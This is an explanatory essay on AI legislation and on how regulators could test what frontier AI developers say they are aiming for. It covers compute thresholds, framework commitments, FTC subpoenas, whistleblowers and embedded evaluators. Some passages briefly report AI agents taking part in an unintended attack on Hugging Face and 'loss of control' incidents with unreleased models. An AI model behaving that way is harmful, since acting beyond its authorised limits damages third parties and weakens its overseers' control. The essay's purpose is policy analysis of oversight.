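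According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, Casar told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement. Reason found that the term appears only once in the text, without a definition. The missing definition makes little difference to a company tempted to rename its research, because the ban depends on whether a system can automate or speed up AI research. The omission would matter more in the "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement that Casar proposed in November, because a bill built around the term would need to define it.

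Stan reports that the bill would also pause all work on "advanced AI", which its section-by-section summary defines as systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had enough staff and clear rules. Developers would then have to submit plans before building and get approval before public deployment. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face forced dissolution.

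Three less drastic federal proposals, also under discussion by December 2026, would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would apply mainly when a developer wants to release an advanced model, which would require approval. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards, so it would rely on evaluations and the power to block a model.

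### One project under three names

Imagine a company with $2 billion in yearly revenue that trains a model with one trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, on 30 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. Engineers estimate the calculations needed to train a standard model by multiplying the two figures by six:

- 6 × 10¹² parameters × 3 × 10¹³ tokens = 1.8 × 10²⁶ calculations

The company announces the project as "AGI". A few months later it renames the project "humanist superintelligence", Microsoft's phrase, and then releases the model in California, New York and the EU as an "advanced assistant".

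| Law | Facts that decide | Result under all three names |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ calculations; over $500 million in revenue | The company must publish and follow a safety framework, issue a transparency report and report incidents |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same two thresholds | Similar duties, with 72 hours to report an incident |
| EU AI Act | Broad abilities; over 10²⁵ calculations | The Act presumes systemic risk, so the company must notify the Commission, test the model and reduce the risks |
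| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, if Congress passed it | At least 10²⁵ operations; any listed trait; performance compared with people | The pause applies, and so does the ban if the model shows a listed trait or meets the definition |

Using less training text or having lower revenue would reduce the company's legal obligations far more than changing the name. If the company used half as much text, the total would fall to 9 × 10²⁵ calculations. The Californian and New York laws would then no longer cover the model, but it would still be above the EU's threshold and the one in the Sanders bill. If the company kept the original model but had revenue of $400 million, California would still require a transparency report but not a safety framework.

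Splitting training into stages would not necessarily take a company outside the law either. SB 53 counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. A company that stopped at 9 × 10²⁵ calculations, released the model as an assistant and then used another 2 × 10²⁵ to improve it would reach 1.1 × 10²⁶ and cross the threshold.

A new name would not bring a system under the law either. Under Trump's September order, a government memo might now call an agency's spam filter "super intelligence", but the Sanders bill would not cover the filter because it would not outperform people across most domains.

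### Where a company's own description matters

A company's words can still affect its legal duties when the law relies on them. The clearest example is the EU AI Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, which cover uses such as screening job applicants and assessing people for loans. Whether these rules apply depends largely on a system's "intended purpose", which the Act defines by what the provider writes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation.

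If the imaginary company advertised its advanced assistant as a tool for ranking job applicants, it would probably take on the high-risk duties. If it sold the same model for general office work and told customers not to use it in hiring, a customer who did so anyway could take on those duties instead. OpenAI relied on this difference between a model and its uses in 2022, when it argued to EU officials that GPT-3 was not high-risk by itself. Whether the high-risk duties apply depends on how the company describes the system's job, and "AGI" and "advanced assistant" are both too general to settle that. Neither name would affect the separate duties for general-purpose models.

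SB 53's definition of a foundation model also depends partly on the developer's purpose, because the developer must have designed the model for "generality of output". A company could claim that it designed its model only to write software, but that would be hard to defend if it had trained the model on most of the public internet and sold it to law firms.

Large developers have more control over their safety frameworks, because they write the rules that SB 53 then makes them follow. A company that had promised an outside audit "before we deploy AGI" could call its model an advanced assistant and argue that the promise did not apply. Avoiding the audit would be much harder if the company had promised one for any model that could do most of its researchers' work unaided. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex also depended on an unclear term, in that case "long-range autonomy".

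A company can also rewrite its framework. SB 53 requires it to publish any material change within 30 days and give its reasons, so outsiders would at least see that the company had dropped a promise about AGI. The law does not require any new promise to be as strict as the old one.

The ban on misleading statements covers catastrophic risk and compliance with the framework, so calling an AGI project an "assistant" would not normally break it. A developer would very likely break it by telling the public that a model could not help to make a biological weapon after internal tests had shown that it could. The law exempts statements made in good faith that are reasonable in the circumstances, which makes omissions harder to judge. For example, Anthropic's public statement about its research speed in August 2026 matched its best estimate but left out its staff's view that the true figure might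 be higher. A prosecutor would have to show that such an omission was materially misleading and concerned a risk the law covers.

The Sanders bill's criminal penalties would cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones, according to Reason. Prosecutors could therefore use an executive's description of the company as evidence. An executive who had called the company "a superintelligence research company", as Altman called OpenAI in June 2025, would struggle to convince a jury that the danger of building superintelligence had never come up. One who had always spoken of building an assistant might have a better chance, even though the same legal definition would apply to both. If the bill became law, it would give companies a stronger legal reason to soften their language than any current law does.

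The largest gap is for systems that a company uses only internally. This matters because OpenAI's stated target, an automated AI researcher, could do its work without ever being sold. In California, a developer has to publish a transparency report only when it deploys a model. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that large developers must still assess catastrophic risk from internal use and send the state a summary every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Officials would therefore learn something about an internal system from these summaries, even though the public might not.

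The EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. A company would therefore have a reason to call its automated researcher a prototype. But the Act's preamble states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. A regulator could challenge the description by checking whether the system was still an experiment or was already doing the company's everyday research.

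The federal proposals differ most on this point. Requiring approval before release, as the MONITOR Act would, would do little about a model its developer never released. The SAFE AI Act's resident evaluators could see such a model in use, and the Sanders bill would prohibit internal deployment of any system with one of the listed traits.

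## How regulators can check stated goals against conduct

Officials can apply most current laws without knowing what a developer ultimately wants to build, but knowing would help them judge whether a company is misleading them and prepare for systems that don't exist yet. A company's budget, internal targets and employees are better evidence of its goal than its slogans, but most of this evidence is private and all of it can mislead.

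### Spending, targets and hiring

A company that only wants to sell today's chatbots needs computing power mainly to run them for customers. One that wants superintelligence also needs a great deal for experiments. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $7 billion on computing power in 2024, with about $5 billion going to research and development and $2 billion to running models for users:

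- $5 billion ÷ $7 billion ≈ 71% for research and development

Spending such a large share on experiments fits a company with aims well beyond its current products, but a company preparing next year's chatbot would also spend heavily on them. The estimate also describes OpenAI when it was much smaller. To infer a goal, a regulator would need to know what the experiments were for, especially how many aimed to automate AI research.

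Percentages can also hide a change in what a company is counting. In 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligence. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reported in 2024 that Jan Leike, a former OpenAI safety researcher, had said the company did not keep its commitment, and that Altman had reaffirmed a pledge of at least 20% for safety. As OpenAI builds more data centres, 20% of its total computing power becomes much larger than 20% of what it had secured in 2023. A regulator would have to establish which total the company meant and which work counts as safety before checking the figure.

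Developers seldom publish such breakdowns. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists information about computing power and training as commercially sensitive. An agency would usually need a subpoena, a specific legal power or the developer's consent to see the breakdowns.

Internal targets show more directly what a company is trying to do. OpenAI has announced a target of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A regulator would also want to know who is responsible for that target, how many chips they have and whether anyone's bonus depends on meeting it, because a target with no budget may be only an aspiration.

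Job adverts are public, but recruiters have reason to exaggerate the ambition of the work, and a team with "superintelligence" in its name may work on ordinary products such as a shopping assistant. Headcount will also become less informative as AI does more of the research, because a project with ten people directing thousands of AI agents would look minor on a staff list.

### Statements that carry liability

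Executives have more reason to be careful when a false statement could lead to a lawsuit or prosecution. US law protects many forecasts by listed companies from investors' lawsuits if they come with suitable warnings, but not forecasts made in an initial public offering. A prospectus like Anthropic's is therefore better evidence of a company's plans than a podcast. It can still mislead, because readers can't tell which of its many protective warnings the executives take seriously. The Securities and Exchange Commission can ask a company to explain or correct its prospectus before the company sells shares.

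Knowingly lying to a congressional committee about an important fact can be a crime even if the witness is not under oath. Prosecuting someone over a forecast is much harder, since Altman, for example, could be honestly wrong about AGI arriving during Trump's term. Senators would learn more by asking a company how much of its research computing goes to automating AI research than by asking whether it is building AGI.

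OpenAI also made commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who let it restructure in October 2025. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, they secured 20 concessions. When OpenAI's directors decide safety and security matters, they must consider only the company's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. The company must also adopt its Charter as the principles for carrying out that mission and publish an annual report on its progress.

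These terms give the Charter's promise to assist a rival more weight than posting it on a website would. But Not For Private Gain still calls on OpenAI to confirm that it stands by the promise and to explain how it would carry it out. The two attorneys general have good reason to ask what OpenAI means by AGI, because the duties they negotiated depend on the term.

Regulators can also compare a company's binding promises with its voluntary ones. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of the older Preparedness Framework. The older framework covers models that OpenAI uses internally, and in it OpenAI promises to stop further development if a model reaches critical ability in areas such as AI research. The newer one mostly covers models that OpenAI releases,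 and it omits that promise.

OpenAI may want to avoid legal liability for its internal research, where it would try to build an automated researcher. Or its lawyers may have written down only what the law required, as lawyers often do. A regulator can ask OpenAI to explain the gap, but can't establish from the gap alone what OpenAI intends.

### Documents a company has to hand over

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, can demand documents that a company would never publish. On 14 October 2026 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Subpoenas AI Companies Over Security Breaches Amid Shifting White House Policy*. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the agency wanted marketing materials and records of safety incidents and safeguards, and planned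 to seek testimony from top executives. FTC subpoenas compel people to testify to the agency itself, although CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* suggests that the executives would testify before Congress.

With both sets of documents, the FTC could compare what the companies told customers about safety with what their staff knew, which could expose whether they downplayed danger. The comparison would reveal less about their goals, because the investigation concerns consumer protection and a company can hide its long-term plans from Congress without deceiving any customers.

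The FTC has a broader power under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. In January 2024, it used this power to order Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to provide their partnership agreements, the strategic reasons behind them and the topics of regular meetings within 45 days. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft included the AGI clause at the time, so the request probably covered it. But *FTC opens investigation into Big Tech's partnerships with leading AI startups* (O'Brien, 2024) reported that the agency was looking for harm to competition.

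The FTC could use a similar order to ask developers for their internal definitions of AGI, their research targets and any instructions about which words executives should use with lawmakers. This seems to be the best existing tool for finding any memo that would prove or disprove Tegmark's charge. But a company's lawyers decide which documents answer the request, staff who expect an investigation may write less down, and the FTC generally has to keep what it receives confidential.

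Private lawsuits can put documents on the public record. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a rival, sued the company, alleging that it had departed from its nonprofit mission. The exhibits include emails Sam Altman sent Musk in 2015, before OpenAI existed. In May, Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" and wrote that the project would "aggressively support all regulation". A month later he described the mission as creating the first general AI.

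The emails show that Altman stated the same goal in private that OpenAI later stated in public. They don't show why he belittled the term "AGI" ten years later. Parties to a lawsuit also choose exhibits that help them win, so an email may misrepresent what most people at the company thought.

In testimony in the same case, Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, said the committee had twice formally asked the company to delay models and that its requests for more data had delayed others. Not For Private Gain found this encouraging but noted that the public doesn't know when or why the committee acted. The delays suggest that OpenAI sometimes puts safety ahead of speed, though a company can delay one model and still be fully committed to superintelligence.

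More documents may emerge from California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in November 2026. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and a company culture that puts growth ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

Officials who can't compel disclosure depend on companies to disclose voluntarily. Liam Byrne, who chairs a business committee in the UK House of Commons, asked Anthropic on 27 November for the unredacted version of METR's report on how fast the company's research is accelerating. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, repeating the company's argument that the omitted details could help other developers move faster.

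Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that a reason not to publish information doesn't justify withholding it from a committee doing essential scrutiny. Anthropic could still worry about leaks, but its stated concern about rivals applies much less to a confidential request. Byrne's committee had already listed the lack of legal powers to access models among ten weaknesses in British safeguards, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

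### Reports by employees

Employees may know what a company plans and why it describes those plans as it does. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* reports that more than two dozen sources told Axios that Anthropic and OpenAI were struggling to control unreleased models, and that some insiders wanted new training to stop. Anonymous accounts are hard to assess, and staff who talk to reporters may be more worried than their colleagues. Representative Greg Casar responded that Americans should hear from the employees directly.

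SB 53 protects employees who work on serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. It probably would not protect an employee who reported instructions telling executives not to say "AGI" to senators, because a choice of words is not a catastrophic danger and usually not a violation. Federal securities law might protect the employee if the company had also misled investors.

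Contracts and the fear of dismissal can also keep people quiet. The Decoder reported that in May 2024 OpenAI removed terms that had required employees to stay silent and had allowed the company to take back stock options they had already received. More recently, it fired three safety researchers closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in, apparently for improperly sharing information with outsiders. thezvi warns in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the firings could discourage others from sharing anything. People who have lost their jobs may hold a grudge, so a regulator should check their accounts against documents where possible.

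### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Amodei and Altman both promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), such evaluators can watch models being trained, follow the decisions behind them and talk to staff. They would see a company's real goal more clearly than any outsider has, but the access varies.

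Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describe the terms under which six METR employees now work at Anthropic. OpenAI made agreements with four organisations in November. The fullest public accounts concern Apollo Research, whose terms thezvi quotes, and Transluce, which published its own terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

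| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams have, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected alignment tests and many past transcripts |
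| Employees | May share information as they would with a colleague, outside the excluded categories | Pre-approved staff; Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with others | Researchers whom OpenAI makes available |
| What the company can remove or block | Information in narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on models used only internally |
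| What evaluators can say about it | Whether they think the redactions were justified | How redactions affect their conclusions | Whether restrictions affected their conclusions |

Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. The confirmation requirement guards against gossip, but it would also make it hard to publish an employee's account of why executives stopped using a word, since there may be no other source.

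OpenAI's other two agreements are narrower or less clear. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and error. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Under OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company can also ask assessors to delay publication. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI had already said in September that it wanted time to fix problems first. It is sensible to fix a security hole before describing it in public, but a delay could also hold back a finding until after a vote on a bill or the release of the model it concerns.

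Transluce states that its access is not "employee-like". The researcher Sydney Von Arx told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Staff would probably discuss plans and wording candidly on Slack. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for such evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

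More access helps only if evaluators can analyze what they receive. After the Hugging Face break-in, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose output was often wrong or overconfident, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models matters most for checking OpenAI's stated goals, because its automated researcher might never become a product. Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee, so some directors of OpenAI's nonprofit will see them, but regulators and the public will not. thezvi adds that none of the four organisations will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

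Anthropic gives METR better terms than it gives its other evaluators. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs approval before it publishes. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that METR's team can sometimes see model architecture after internal approval, but can't share its work even with METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects.

People who spoke to Reuters for *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* said that Anthropic and OpenAI had wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish as recently as 5 October. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. The companies still choose their evaluators. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic also pays one of them, the consultancy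 Accenture, and admits that pooled or government funding would be better.

### The FDA's intended-use rule

Regulators in other fields already judge purpose by conduct. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether to regulate a product as a medical device partly by what its maker intends it to do. Under the FDA's rule on medical devices, 21 CFR 801.4, intended use means the "objective intent" of those legally responsible for the product's labelling. The FDA can infer that intent from their statements, the product's design and the circumstances in which they distribute it.

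Suppose a company labels a lamp as decoration but trains its sales staff to visit psychiatric clinics and discuss depression. The FDA could conclude, despite the label, that the company intends the lamp as a treatment and regulate it as a medical device. But the agency can't infer that a maker intends an unapproved use of an approved device merely because the maker knows that doctors use it that way, as a 2021 amendment made clear.

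An AI law could likewise define a "superintelligence programme" by its purpose and let officials infer that purpose from research targets, spending and the design of training runs. Calling the programme an "assistant" would then make little difference. The EU's "intended purpose" test gives companies more control over how the purpose is determined.

The comparison has limits. The FDA usually examines a product that a company distributes, whereas a developer could work towards superintelligence for years without releasing anything. A lamp's design and customers can also indicate a fairly specific use, but a developer could use the same chips, staff and model for an office assistant or an automated researcher. The FDA can act on what it infers because Congress made intended use part of the definition of a medical device, but no American law in force imposes duties on a company simply because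 it intends to build superintelligence.

Using a company's statements against it could encourage executives to say less. The FDA faces the same problem, but it can buy the product and see who sells it to whom. Without access to internal records, an AI regulator would mostly catch companies that speak openly about their goals.

### How much a dropped word should count

A calculation with invented numbers shows why regulators should give conduct more weight than wording. Suppose a regulator thinks there is an even chance that a company is still pursuing superintelligence. The regulator then learns that the company has stopped using the word and runs a large internal programme to automate AI research.

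The weight of each fact depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how often the fact occurs among companies that still have the goal divided by how often it occurs among companies that have given it up. A ratio of 1 would leave the regulator's estimate unchanged.

| Invented evidence | Companies that still pursue superintelligence | Companies that gave it up | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
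| Stops using the word | 50% | 60% | 50 ÷ 60 ≈ 0.83 |
| Runs a large programme to automate AI research | 60% | 6% | 60 ÷ 6 = 10 |

The regulator starts with odds of 1 to 1 and multiplies them by each ratio:

- After the dropped word: 1 × 0.83 = 0.83 to 1, or about 45%
- After the research programme: 0.83 × 10 = 8.3 to 1, or about 89%

Without the dropped word, the research programme would have brought the estimate to about 91%. The wording therefore lowered the final estimate by only two percentage points. Companies that abandon a goal usually stop talking about it, so silence alone can't show that a company is still secretly pursuing it.

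The result depends heavily on the second ratio. If 30% of companies without the goal also ran such programmes, perhaps to make ordinary products more cheaply, that ratio would be only 2 and the final estimate would be about 63%. A regulator would do better to investigate the programme's purpose than to count words in speeches.

The programme's budget and its staff list are largely the same evidence, so multiplying by 10 for each would raise the estimate to almost 99% without good reason. If the company had ordered staff in a memo to keep the goal but drop the word, the ratio for that memo would be enormous, because a company that had given up the goal would hardly ever write one.

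### The case for ignoring goals

Some of these difficulties would disappear if regulators looked only at what AI systems can do. Dangerous abilities can appear without anyone aiming for them. About 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face that OpenAI had not intended, and Not For Private Gain reports that the company needed a week to realise its models were responsible. A rule about goals would not have caught those agents. Tests of ability are also easier to defend in court than theories about what executives want, and they don't penalise a company for being frank.

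Tests can only measure a model that exists, and the rules may not be ready when it arrives. OpenAI had planned to update its Preparedness Framework before any model reached the "Critical" level. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI then gave Astra that rating for cyber capability while the framework still contained no safeguards for models at that level. If a company can be unprepared for its own model, a regulator who waits for test results will probably act even later.

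Knowing a company's goal helps officials prepare. An agency that takes OpenAI's 2028 target seriously can start designing tests for automated research now, hire people who understand it and ask how staff will check the system's work. Byrne's committee wants a British regulator that could pause high-risk training. That regulator would have to make decisions about models before anyone could test the finished versions.

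Regulators can use a company's goals to choose where to inspect, and the measured abilities of its AI systems to determine which duties apply. With this approach, officials who wrongly conclude that a company is pursuing superintelligence waste some inspectors' time. If that conclusion could trigger a ban, the same mistake might close a business that was only building office software.
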